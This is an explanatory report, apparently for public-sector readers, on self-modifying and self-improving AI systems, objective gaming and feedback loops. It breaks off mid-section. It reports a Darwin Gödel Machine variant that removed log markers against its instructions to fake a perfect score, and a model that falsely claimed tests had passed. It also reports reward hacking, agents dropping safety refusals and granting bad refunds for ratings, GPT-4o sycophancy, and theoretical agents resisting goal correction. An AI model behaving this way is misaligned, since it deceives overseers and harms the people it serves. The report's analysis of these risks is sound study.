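An agent that solves 50 per cent of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30 per cent and has no children gets 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be chosen as a parent. A separate language model then reads the parent's log from a failed task and suggests one general improvement, which the parent writes into its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. About half of the new agents in the main experiment met this condition.

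Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source software, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On the full set of Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had added tools to their own code for viewing selected lines and replacing single passages. They had also changed it to make several attempts at a task and have a language model pick the best one. Two of the versions that led to the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and the simple rule in the benefits office example would have deleted both.

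The team also ran the experiment with parts of the method removed. The Polyglot figures here come from a smaller set of tasks:

| Method | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent writes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Only the latest working agent is kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |

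On SWE-bench, 19 of the 30 points of improvement remained when the first agent wrote all the changes, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on agents getting better at improving themselves. The archive seems to have mattered more. These comparisons are rough, because Zhang and colleagues report only three repeat runs, all of the full method on Polyglot.

They also argue that the improvements are general because they help with other language models. On SWE-bench, the best agent solved 59.5 per cent of tasks with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19 per cent for the starting agent. But on Polyglot, with two other models, the best agent scored little more than one point higher than the starting agent, which is weak support for the claim.

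One run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and produced 80 new versions in about two weeks, or nearly six a day. If an official spent two days examining each version, as in the benefits office's monthly review, examining all 80 would take 160 working days.

The agents ran under strict time limits in *sandboxes*, which are closed-off computing environments. The researchers monitored the changes, and the archive recorded which agent descended from which. The researchers never used the agents in real software development, and they found no harmful or malicious behaviour.

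### A perfect score from a missing marker

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in the language model. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using the tool. In one case it wrote that six software tests had passed, although it had run none of them.

To detect such false claims, the researchers had the agent's code add markers to the log whenever a tool ran. A model that imitated the log would copy the markers too, so a marker in the model's own text showed that the claim was false. An agent could score up to 1 for making no false claims, and up to 2 if it also used tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over three tasks.

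In a run of 150 rounds, one variant scored 1.67 out of 2.0 without cheating. Its ancestors had improved the records of tool use and tried remedies such as deleting false claims from the output. Another variant reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes, by removing the markers from the log against its instructions. The model then had no markers to copy, and the checking program found none, but the model still made false claims.

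The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agents because this kind of manipulation was more frequent when agents could see it. Hiding the program was not enough, because the agent's own code produced the log that the program checked. A benefits office would have the same problem if it scored its agent by the number of complaints but let the agent maintain the complaints register. It would have to protect the register as well as the program that counts the entries.

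Selecting the variant with the highest score would have meant selecting the wrong one. An official reading the code might also have missed the problem, because a comment beside the change describes it as a switch to a "structured format". The result doesn't show that the agent meant to deceive anyone, since tidying the log in good faith would have earned the same score.

Evidence is mixed on how common such manipulation is. An appendix to *SpecBench* (2026) follows agents that repeatedly optimise a piece of code. The measured score rose without a real gain in 26.4 per cent of cases after 10 steps and 57.8 per cent after 100. By contrast, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) found less manipulation in later generations of a self-improving agent. On 38 tasks outside the selection test, the first agent manipulated its score in 55 per cent of cases, a late descendant in 32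 per cent, and an agent designed by people in 39 per cent.

These results are compatible because the appendix measures how behavior changes as an agent works longer on the same problem, while the other paper compares different agents. An office could get a better-behaved agent from the loop and still see more manipulation the longer that agent works to improve one score.

### When the weights change

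SEAL, the system presented in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), lets a language model change its own weights, which the Darwin Gödel Machine did not do. The model reads a new text and writes a *self-edit*, which contains training material and sometimes training settings. From a circular on housing allowance, it might write, "A tenant who moves in March has to apply again." A training program adjusts the model's weights using these sentences, and the model then answers questions without seeing the circular.

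SEAL has two nested loops. The inner loop turns one self-edit into one updated model. The outer loop tries several self-edits for each text, tests the updated models, and trains SEAL to write more self-edits like the successful ones. As *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out, a self-edit could in principle be any code, but SEAL can only choose training data and settings, which a fixed procedure then applies.

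In the main test, a small model answered 32.7 per cent of the questions correctly before any training. Training on the passage alone raised this to 33.5 per cent. Adding the model's own notes raised it to 39.7 per cent, and after two rounds of the outer loop it reached 47.0 per cent. Using notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, instead gave 46.3 per cent.

SEAL also solved visual puzzles after choosing its own training settings. It succeeded in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5 per cent), compared with 8 of 40 (20 per cent) without the outer loop. The researchers had picked the eight puzzles because the model could solve them with the right settings.

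When Zweiger and colleagues gave SEAL one passage after another, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse. They had not trained it to retain old knowledge. If a benefits office taught its model new housing rules this way, the model might make more mistakes about disability payments. An official can read a new line in a notes file and object to it, but she could not tell from a list of changed weights which rules the model had forgotten.

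SEAL is also slow to train, because testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds. Each passage needs questions with known answers, and someone would have to write them for every new circular, though this would give an official a say in what the model learns.

### Newer systems

Several systems from 2026 loosen the limits on these designs. *Hyperagents* (2026) builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine but lets the agent rewrite the procedure that generates its changes. If the benefits office had such an agent, the update rule approved in January might not be the one producing new versions in June.

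*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) improves the proposed changes by comparing how several agents handled the same task. Earlier systems usually based each change on one agent's failure at one task. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, a 2025 system that changes its own tools while it works. If a public service used such a system to process applications, different versions of it could handle two applications made on the same morning.

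Other researchers work on forgetting. The system in *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) writes each incoming text into its weights and learns where to place the update. Its training rewards it for taking in new material and also accounts for what it forgets.

Reducing how much a model forgets would not solve the problem of approval. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning after release is the loss of certification, not the computing time, because test reports and sign-offs all refer to one particular set of weights.

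### Agents that became less safe

A loop that tests only whether an agent does its job can miss damage elsewhere. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, took existing self-improvement methods and looked at what they did to safety. They call harmful change of this kind *misevolution*. It needs no attacker, since it can arise as a side effect of ordinary improvement. The study covers four routes:

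| What changes | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Safety tests before and after self-training | Every model trained on data it generated itself became less safe |
| Memory | Requests for harmful code | Refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| Tools | 25 pairs of tasks, eight models | Agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of second tasks |
| Workflow | Requests for harmful code | Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |

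In the memory test, a coding agent fixed software over three rounds and saved the strategies it drew from this work. Its weights stayed the same. With those strategies in its prompt, it refused far fewer harmful requests, and the share of these requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

An agent's workflow is the order in which its steps run. After optimisation, the agent made three attempts at each task and picked one. This seemingly harmless change tended to favour more detailed answers, and when a request was harmful, a more detailed program could also be more dangerous.

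In the tool test, an agent first did a harmless job, such as unpacking a compressed file, and could save the program it wrote. The next task was similar but contained a trap, such as a file built to write outside its folder. The unsafe rate ranged from 56 to 76 per cent across the eight models. The paper's introduction gives "over 76%", but only GPT-4o reached 76. There is no matching figure for agents that write a new program for the second task. They might have been unsafe just as often, so this result is weaker evidence that self-modification caused the harm.

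The experiment most like the work of a public office concerned customer ratings. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases from sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and feedback followed by a new request. None of the models acted unsafely without the history, but with it they did so in 71.8 per cent of cases on average. For example, a medical agent that had received good feedback for past reassurances told a man with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply.

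The team also simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. It remained safe up to round 50. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. By the test at round 60, its safety had collapsed.

Public services differ from these experiments. People applying for housing benefit rarely ask for malicious software, so a drop in refusals would matter less in a benefits office than in an office that writes code. The researchers also designed the 40 histories to tempt the agent into a mistake. The 71.8 per cent figure therefore measures how easily a misleading history sways a model, not how often such histories occur. The tests included neither an official who reviews the agent's work nor a claimant who can appeal.

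Still, the refund mechanism could easily apply to public services. If an agent's notes link quick decisions with praise, the agent might start closing claims that are missing just one document. Its measured performance would improve, and the people most affected might not know how to complain.

Simple remedies helped only partly. When the researchers told agents to treat memories as references instead of rules, unsafe behaviour in the rating cases fell from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's safe rate from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent.

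Agents can also lose useful skills when their memory fills up. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026), agents could save only 30 skills, and new skills replaced older ones that were still useful. A benefits agent with such a limit might lose its procedure for heating allowances over the summer and have to relearn it from the first claimants in October.

### What public bodies run now

Recent news reports describe government agents that carry out tasks. In May 2026 the United Arab Emirates launched agents for tax auditing, procurement, customer service and technical support, according to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026). The country wants agents to deliver half of all government services within two years. In South Korea, an assistant that recommends services and links to the application handled 30 million conversations between March and June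 2026, according to the consultancy Cognizant's blog post *AI and the future of public services under fiscal pressure* (2026). The United Kingdom announced trials of agents that fill in forms and book appointments. Nationwide use could come at the end of 2027, according to Windows Report's *UK Government Plans AI Agents for Public Services*.

In the United States, plans seem to be ahead of practice. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* reports that more than half of federal agencies are planning agent pilots. Fewer than a third have an oversight framework, and fewer than a third have a documented procedure for switching an agent off. The State Department plans to introduce agents, but its 2025 inventory didn't explicitly list any, according to FedScoop's *State Department is gearing up to ‘roll out agentic AI’*. The same article quotes a GAO report's author, who thought it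 was too early to tell how widely the federal government uses agents.

The software company Salesforce says that an agent supporting tax advocacy is already live at a government agency, which MeriTalk's *Salesforce’s Paul Tatum* does not name. In October 2026, Google launched a preview of a government platform, with the Department of Health and Human Services among its early users. About two weeks later, Amy Gleason, a senior official at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, said that employees there and at the department lacked agent capabilities, according to MeriTalk's *Gleason Envisions AI Agent-Assisted Government Services*. Her statement is consistent with the launch if only a few people have access to the preview.

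This coverage includes no documented public deployment of an agent that rewrites its own code. That is weak evidence that none exists, because the articles and the official inventories contain very little information about what can change while a system is in use.

Google's platform is a partial exception. According to MeriTalk's *Google Launches Gemini for Government Services, With HHS Among Early Users* (2026), the platform comes with ready-made skills that keep the agent within defined workflows, and Google does not train its base models on customer data without consent. The training promise covers the models' weights but doesn't rule out an agent that keeps notes between cases.

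Notes are probably the most likely way for self-modification to enter a public office, because they require no access to code or weights and a supplier can sell them as a convenience. Before signing a contract, an office can check for them, for example by running a hundred trial claims through the agent and looking for anything the agent saved during one claim and read during another.

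## Improving the measured score at the expense of the public purpose

Goodhart's law, which goes back to a remark on monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It applies to people as well as software. For self-modifying systems, the worry takes the form of an argument with four premises:

1. The objective is an imperfect measure of the public purpose.
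2. Self-modification tries more options than the designers examined.
3. Some of these options raise the measure and harm the purpose.
4. The test that selects changes looks only at the measure, so it cannot tell these options from real improvements.

If all four premises are true, the system is likely to adopt a harmful change at some point and record it as an improvement.

### A target of money recovered per hour

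Suppose the benefits office is short of staff and changes its model's objective from the number of wrong payments found to the euros recovered per hour of staff time. All the figures in this example are invented. The office still checks 1,000 claims a month, at two hours per check. In half the checks, the papers look wrong and the office demands €600 back. Of every 50 demands, 20 are mistaken. If the claimant contests a demand, staff spend another eight hours on the case and withdraw the demand if it was mistaken. If she doesn't contest it, the demand stands.

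| Demand | Contested? | Recovered | Hours | Euros per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | No | €600 | 2 | 300 |
| Right | Yes | €600 | 10 | 60 |
| Mistaken | No | €600 | 2 | 300 |
| Mistaken | Yes | €0 | 10 | 0 |

A mistaken demand that nobody contests gets the same score as a correct uncontested demand, and five times the score of a correct demand that the claimant contests.

Some claimants tend to contest demands and others rarely do, but wrong payments are equally common in both groups. Out of 50 demands, people who tend to contest will challenge 30, including 18 of the 20 mistaken ones, while people who rarely contest will challenge five, including two of the mistaken ones. The model has no field for the tendency to contest, but it has one for changes of address, and people who have just moved often miss the letter and so don't contest the demand. The update rule therefore raises the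 weight on changes of address, and by June most checks fall on people who rarely contest.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on people who rarely contest | 500 | 900 |
| Staff hours | 3,400 | 2,600 |
| Money recovered | €240,000 | €278,400 |
| Recovered per hour (the objective) | €70.60 | €107.10 |
| Mistaken demands that stand | 100 | 164 |
| Correct decisions out of 1,000 | 900 | 836 |

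The score has risen by 52 per cent. In both months the office recovered €180,000 from people who owed it, so the whole increase of €38,400 came from people who owed nothing. Nobody wrote a rule to pick claimants who don't defend themselves, and an official who saw such a rule would probably have rejected it.

Some of this happens without any self-modification. In the United States, the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) supports low-income workers through the tax system. The IRS conducts about 70 per cent of its audits by letter and generally disallows the claimed item if it gets no reply in time (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*). *The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners* (Guyton, Leibel and colleagues, 2024) reports that many people lost the credit because they did not reply or sent too little evidence.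 Some of them were presumably not entitled to it, but the lack of a reply doesn't show how many.

A target based on money collected per hour would also favour these audits. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* reports that the IRS can close an average EITC audit in five hours, while high-income taxpayers' returns are far more complex and bring in less money per hour.

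### How well the premises hold up

An imperfect objective may still be good enough. A traffic signal program that minimises queues, for example, does roughly what drivers want. A bad objective may also be easy to repair. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most known cases of *reward hacking*, in which a system exploits a loophole in its objective, are benign, and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective.

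But someone has to notice the fault first. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although the IRS does not record race. Among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, much of the gap arises because the main model for selecting audits is designed to find overclaimed credits. In simulations, a model designed to find all underreported tax selected Black claimants less often than others and found more unpaid tax, though each audit cost more. Both objectives could be described as "finding errors in tax returns", and the researchers had to analyze about 148 million returns to show how much their effects differ.

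The premise about search is weaker for simple systems. The designers decide what the system can change, and engineers can test thousands of combinations of three weights before the office uses any of them. Marklund and colleagues add that, under the conditions they study, random or simple behaviour is safe and the danger comes from great competence. A weak optimiser may never find the harmful options, but in the benefits office changing one weight was enough to reach one. A small range of options protects claimants only if somebody has examined its extremes, and that is hardly possible when an agent writes new code.

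The best evidence against the third premise comes from English hospitals, which had to treat emergency patients within four hours. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found that the target shortened stays by 21 minutes for affected patients. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them because of the target, yet mortality fell by 14 per cent. In the working-paper version, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018) attribute the lives saved to the shorter waits rather than the extra admissions, and call their evidence for this strongly suggestive. Kelman and Friedman, in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, studied all 155 hospital trusts and found large improvements in waiting times and none of the harmful side effects that critics had predicted. The two studies differ on whether the target distorted medical decisions, but both found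 that it did a lot of good despite being crude.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show mathematically why results can differ so much. They write the measure as

M = G + ξ

where G is the real goal and ξ is the error in the measure. Optimising means considering only options whose measured score M is above some bar m, and then raising the bar. Suppose that G and ξ both follow a bell curve and are unrelated, and that G has a variance (a measure of spread) of 3 and ξ a variance of 1. For high bars, the expected value of G is then about 3 ÷ (3 + 1) × m, or 0.75m. Raising the bar by four points brings about three points of real improvement. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case *benign*, because the goal keeps rising even though the correlation between M and G among the top scorers fades to zero.

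The result changes if extreme errors are much more common than on a bell curve and tend to occur where G is low. In one such example, the expected value of G is proportional to 1 ÷ m² when the bar m is high, so doubling the bar cuts it to a quarter. This is the *strong* form of Goodhart's law. A *weak* form lies between these two cases. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes it as the form in which further optimisation becomes useless but not harmful.

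Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that in practice nobody can observe G or ξ directly, so an office cannot look up which case it is in. Shorter waits probably help most emergency patients, which may be why the hospital target worked. Money recovered per hour has no such link to correct decisions, because an uncontested mistake brings in as much as a correct finding. The third premise therefore holds for some objectives but not others.

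An office could use a better test than the one in the last premise. A test that counted correct decisions would reject the June version, but the office would need to know which decisions were correct, and its ordinary records may not show this. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* reports on ambulance trusts, which had to reach 75 per cent of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. In the year to March 2000, only one of the 17 trusts with comparable data exceeded the target. In the year to March 2005, after the government had begun to give trusts star ratings, 14 did. Wales had the same target, but its rate stayed at about 50 per cent.

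The comparison suggests that the ratings had an effect, but response figures alone do not show whether ambulances arrived sooner or staff recorded the times differently. In New Zealand, some hospitals met a six-hour emergency target partly by moving patients to short-stay units that existed only in name, or by stopping the clock. A program that kept whatever practice produced the shortest recorded waits would have kept these practices too.

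### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 the US company OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a language model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this *sycophancy*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a model exploiting quirks in the people who rate its answers instead of giving better answers.

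OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such updates. The model writes several answers, a set of *reward signals* rates them, and training makes the higher-rated answers more likely. The signals rate qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this change, combined with others, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably made the problem worse.

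OpenAI calls this an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effects of the changes. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave the simpler explanation that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's standard tests of the combined update generally looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

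The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI monitored usage, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back before paying users, who were due to get it later on 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

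People trained the new version of GPT-4o, compared it with the old one and decided to release it, so it was a retrained system rather than one that modified itself in service. The episode is evidence of what a change in the objective can do, but not of what happens when nobody approves the changes. It also shows that approval offers limited protection if the people who approve a version rely mainly on figures that miss the same problems as the objective. A system that released its own updates based on these figures would have released this one too, with nobody to hear the testers' doubts.

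### Whether an optimiser would change its own goal

In the cases so far, people chose the objective. A system that can rewrite its own code might also rewrite its objective, for example by replacing the program that calculates euros per hour with one that always returns the highest possible score. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the conditions under which an ideal optimiser would do this.

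In their model, an agent chooses an action at each step and can also change its *policy*, the rules by which it picks actions, or its *utility function*, which gives each step a value between 0 and 1. The agent tries to get the highest total value, but each later step counts for less by a factor γ. If γ is 0.9, the highest possible total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of calculating the value of the future:

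| Agent | Utility function it applies to the future | Policy it expects to follow | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Present or future | Adopts a function that always gives 1 |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one, even if it has just changed it | Is indifferent to changes and may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will have by then | Makes only changes that are harmless by its present function |

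Suppose the benefits office's system earns 0.7 units of utility a month through normal work, for a total of 7. A hedonistic agent would replace its utility function because the new one would give a total of 10. A realistic agent would predict that it would stop recovering money under the new function. If that earned only 0.1 a month as measured by its current function, the total would be 1 instead of 7, so the agent would keep its current function.

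Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent which modifies itself only for a definite gain will keep its utility function. The newer proof also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

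The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. It also assumes that self-modification as such affects neither the utility function nor the agent's predictions about the world, and that the agent starts out as a perfect optimiser. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop the last assumption. Their agent may fall short of the best possible total by a small amount ε, as judged at the start. But a loss at step t counts for only γᵗ⁻¹ of its size at the start, so the agent can accept a much larger loss in the distant future. The largest possible loss, as measured at step t, is about

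ε ÷ γᵗ⁻¹, up to a maximum of 1 ÷ (1 − γ)

With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 0.1 at step 1, about 1.25 at step 25, and 10 from step 45 onward, when the agent could be losing everything. This is a worst case, not a forecast, and it assumes that no one ever corrects the agent. Tětek and colleagues found no such growth over time in agents that optimise perfectly but have slightly wrong information about the world or what people want.

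Even a perfect realistic agent may not be what a public body wants. If its goal is euros recovered per hour, it will keep that goal and resist officials who try to correct it. It might also remove its own random checks, since exploration usually lowers the expected score. The proof also does not cover tampering with the information the utility function uses, as when a Darwin Gödel Machine variant removed markers from its log.

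Most self-improving systems in use today do not calculate what their future versions will do. They keep whatever scores higher on a test, so these theorems don't predict their behaviour. The theorems do show that a stable goal isn't necessarily a good one.

### Remedies in the design of objectives

An office can combine several objectives, for example by adding the percentage of correct decisions, multiplied by a weight, to the euros recovered per hour. June recovers €36.50 more per hour than January but has 6.4 percentage points fewer correct decisions, so June scores higher unless the weight is above about 5.7. Somebody has to decide whether one percentage point of correct decisions is worth €5 an hour, which favours June, or €6, which favours January. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining measures could make the result more robust, partly because the measures' errors would average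 out, but they leave the method to future research. The GPT-4o update shows a risk of this approach, as a new signal can weaken an important old one.

A *hard constraint* is a limit that no gain in the score can outweigh, such as the shortest permitted green at a traffic light. The benefits office could reject any version with fewer than 880 correct decisions per 1,000 checks. This would block the June version, but the system could still increase its checks on people who rarely contest from 500 to 625. It would then recover €80 per hour with exactly 880 correct decisions, so the limit would in effect become the new standard, 20 decisions below January's.

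The office could also exclude certain facts from the model, but other facts may carry the same information. The IRS does not consider race when selecting returns for audit, yet Elzayn and colleagues still found a large racial disparity.

Another remedy is a measure that the optimiser never receives. Each month, officials could re-examine a random sample of closed checks and speak to the claimants, including those who never replied. In this example, samples of 100 would be too small to detect the fall of 6.4 percentage points between January and June, because the margin of error for the difference would be about 9 points. Samples of 400 would reduce it to under 5. The IRS conducts similar random audits for research, and Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 of them to compare different objectives.

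Such a measure is expensive, and it stops being independent if the office keeps submitting new versions of the system until one passes, because the office is then optimising the system for that measure too. The results also have to stay out of the system's training data. But a system trained without them will treat uncontested mistakes as confirmed overpayments, so the office has to choose between using the results to improve the model and keeping them as an independent check on it.

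Finally, the office can freeze the objective, so that only a named official can change it. This stops the system from making its own task easier, but it also preserves any fault in the objective. Marklund and colleagues argue that a fixed objective that rewards outcomes tends to lead to catastrophe if the system pursuing it is capable enough, because making it safe would require an impractical amount of information from its designers. Their proof concerns systems far more capable than a model that ranks benefit claims, but the office could still apply their distinction between rewarding outcomes and rewarding actions. It could score whether an official reached the claimant before demanding money, instead of how much money came in. The system would then be less likely to single out people who miss their letters, but also less likely to discover a better procedure than the one officials already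 know.

Marklund and colleagues also show that limiting a system's capabilities by the right amount can prevent catastrophe and still produce valuable results. In the benefits office, this could mean letting the update rule adjust the weights on income and months since the last check, while fixing the weight on changes of address at 8. The system could then no longer use that weight to target people who have just moved. But that weight needed to fall when the city demolished its housing blocks in spring, and an official would have had to notice this and change it by hand.

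## When a system learns from data its own decisions produced

A *label* is the known result of a past case, such as "correct" or "wrong". The benefits office has labels only for the claims it checks. Researchers call these *selective labels* because earlier decisions determine which cases have one. If the office trains its next model on the claims its last model selected, it creates a *feedback loop*, in which a system's decisions shape the data it learns from next. The EU's AI Act includes a specific duty to address such loops. They affect retrained systems as well as self-modifying ones, because an official who approves each new version may be looking at the same one-sided records.

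### Equal error rates, unequal checks

Suppose half of the office's 100,000 monthly claims come from the north of the city and half from the south, and 5 per cent are wrong in each half. Out of habit, the office checks 600 claims from the north and 400 from the south, which it picks at random within each half. On average it finds 30 wrong claims in the north and 20 in the south. Next month's checks depend on what it does with these numbers:

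| Rule for the next month | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Share out checks by errors found | 600 | 400 |
| Send all checks where more errors turned up | 1,000 | 0 |
| Share out checks by errors found per check | 500 | 500 |

The first rule preserves an unjustified imbalance, and the second sends every check to the north. The office then finds about 50 errors a month in the north and none in the south, so its records seem to confirm the decision every month. In about one month in sixteen, the 400 southern checks would by chance turn up more errors than the 600 northern ones, and the south would get all the checks from then on.

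Dividing by the number of checks solves the problem here because the office picks claims at random within each half. The problem is harder to solve when a model ranks individual claims. If the training program counts unchecked claims as correct, the training data will contain 30 wrong claims out of 50,000 in the north and 20 out of 50,000 in the south, so northerners will look one and a half times as risky as southerners. If the program leaves out unchecked claims, the model learns only from claims that an earlier version flagged as suspicious, and these may be quite unlike the rest.

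Officials can add to the distortion. An experienced checker might pull a file because the claimant sounded evasive on the telephone, something the file does not record. Claims picked this way will probably be wrong more often than others that look the same on paper. The training program can only link the difference to facts in the file, such as the claimant's address.

### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this kind of loop using an urn of coloured balls. One police officer covers two areas, red and black. Each day a computer draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the area of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the computer adds another ball of the same colour. The mix of colours is therefore the system's estimate of where crime happens.

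If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls eventually settles, but not necessarily at one half. The final share is a random draw from a Beta distribution, also used in Thompson sampling, whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with 30 red and 20 black balls, the final share of red averages 60 per cent, and in about two out of three runs it is between 53 and 67 per cent. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely. More days of policing don't correct the error, because the true crime rate only affects how fast the urn fills.

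In the urn model, if the two areas' crime rates differ at all, the share of visits to the area with the higher rate tends towards 100 per cent. This happens even with rates of 10 and 11 per cent. Ensign and colleagues want police to go to each area in proportion to its crime, which in this example would mean about 52 per cent of visits to the second area.

That result describes the very long run, and with rates this similar it would take extremely long to appear. If the two areas start with equal numbers of balls and chance plays no part, the second area's share reaches 60 per cent once its records have grown about 86-fold, and 90 per cent once they have grown 31-billion-fold. No police force will ever record that many crimes, so when the difference in rates is small, the starting data and early luck matter far more in practice than the runaway effect.

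The feedback loop runs faster when the differences are larger and when the system keeps records for less time. In an urn model where each ball represents a record, the urn stops growing if old records expire, so each new ball continues to have a noticeable effect on the mix.

### Drug crime in Oakland

PredPol is a commercial program that predicts where police will record crime. Each recorded incident raises the predicted rate in its area for a while. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used it to look for drug crime. They combined police records with an artificial population of likely drug users built from public health data. According to Ensign and colleagues, the predictions moved far from the estimated true rates, and the program kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods.

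Ensign and colleagues used the same data for their urn model. The area with the most police records had 609 incidents, the next had 379, and a randomly chosen area had 7. Estimated drug use in the three areas was 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents a day, respectively. The first area had 87 times as many records as the third, but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug use.

They gave each ball a 1 per cent chance of disappearing in every round and ran the urn for 1,000 days. They paired the first area with each of the other two, and both times the urn ended up sending all police to the first area. Visits proportional to estimated drug use would have given that area 56.7 per cent of the total in one pairing and 61.0 per cent in the other.

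Crimes that residents report reduce the error, because they enter the records no matter where the officer goes. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the team's equation gives the first area about 60 and 66 per cent of visits, which is only three to five percentage points too many. But this assumes that residents everywhere report crime at the true rate. The benefits office also gets reports, such as tips from neighbours, but more suspicious neighbours may report more often.

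The researchers also ran 300 year-long simulations of PredPol's own prediction model, trained on the previous 180 days of data. Its allocation of police varied wildly between runs, and it remained prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes.

### Discounting what the system went looking for

Ensign and colleagues propose correcting for this by discarding records from each place in proportion to how often police visit it. If the officer goes to the red area 90 per cent of the time, the computer drops 90 per cent of the crimes discovered there and 10 per cent of those discovered in the black area. In the benefits office, the north receives 60 per cent of the checks, so the office would keep 40 per cent of its 30 errors, which leaves 12. It would keep 60 per cent of the 20 errors from the south, which also leaves 12, so the data would correctly show no difference between the two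 areas.

This discards 26 of the 50 findings. The office could keep them all by dividing each count by its share of checks, which gives 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 and 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50. Both corrections change only the input, so the training method can stay the same. In the simulations, the corrected urn moved towards the right proportions, and PredPol fluctuated noisily around them.

The correction can't work if the south gets no checks, because it then has no findings to reweight. Ensign and colleagues also assume that officers discover crime at the true rate, and they accept that their remedy might fail otherwise. If checkers in the north find more errors per check because they search files more thoroughly, reweighting doesn't remove that difference from the data.

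The model also leaves out deterrence by assuming that police visits change which crimes are recorded but not how many occur. The Oakland simulations compare predictions with estimated drug use, not with the results of real patrols. The model and the simulations show how a feedback loop can distort records, but not how much one has distorted policing in any actual city.

### Predictions that change the outcome

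A benefits office's decisions can affect what claimants do as well as what the office sees. People who expect their income to be checked may report it more carefully, and someone whose payment stops may fall behind on rent. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. One of their examples is a bank that charges people more interest because it expects them to default, which makes it harder for them to repay.

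Their framework starts with a model's parameters, θ. The *distribution* D(θ) is the whole pattern of cases and outcomes that results when decisions follow that model. The *loss* measures the model's error on one case, and the *performative risk* is the average loss on the distribution that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = average loss of θ on cases from D(θ)

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if retraining on D(θ) gives back the same θ. Retraining means repeating this step:

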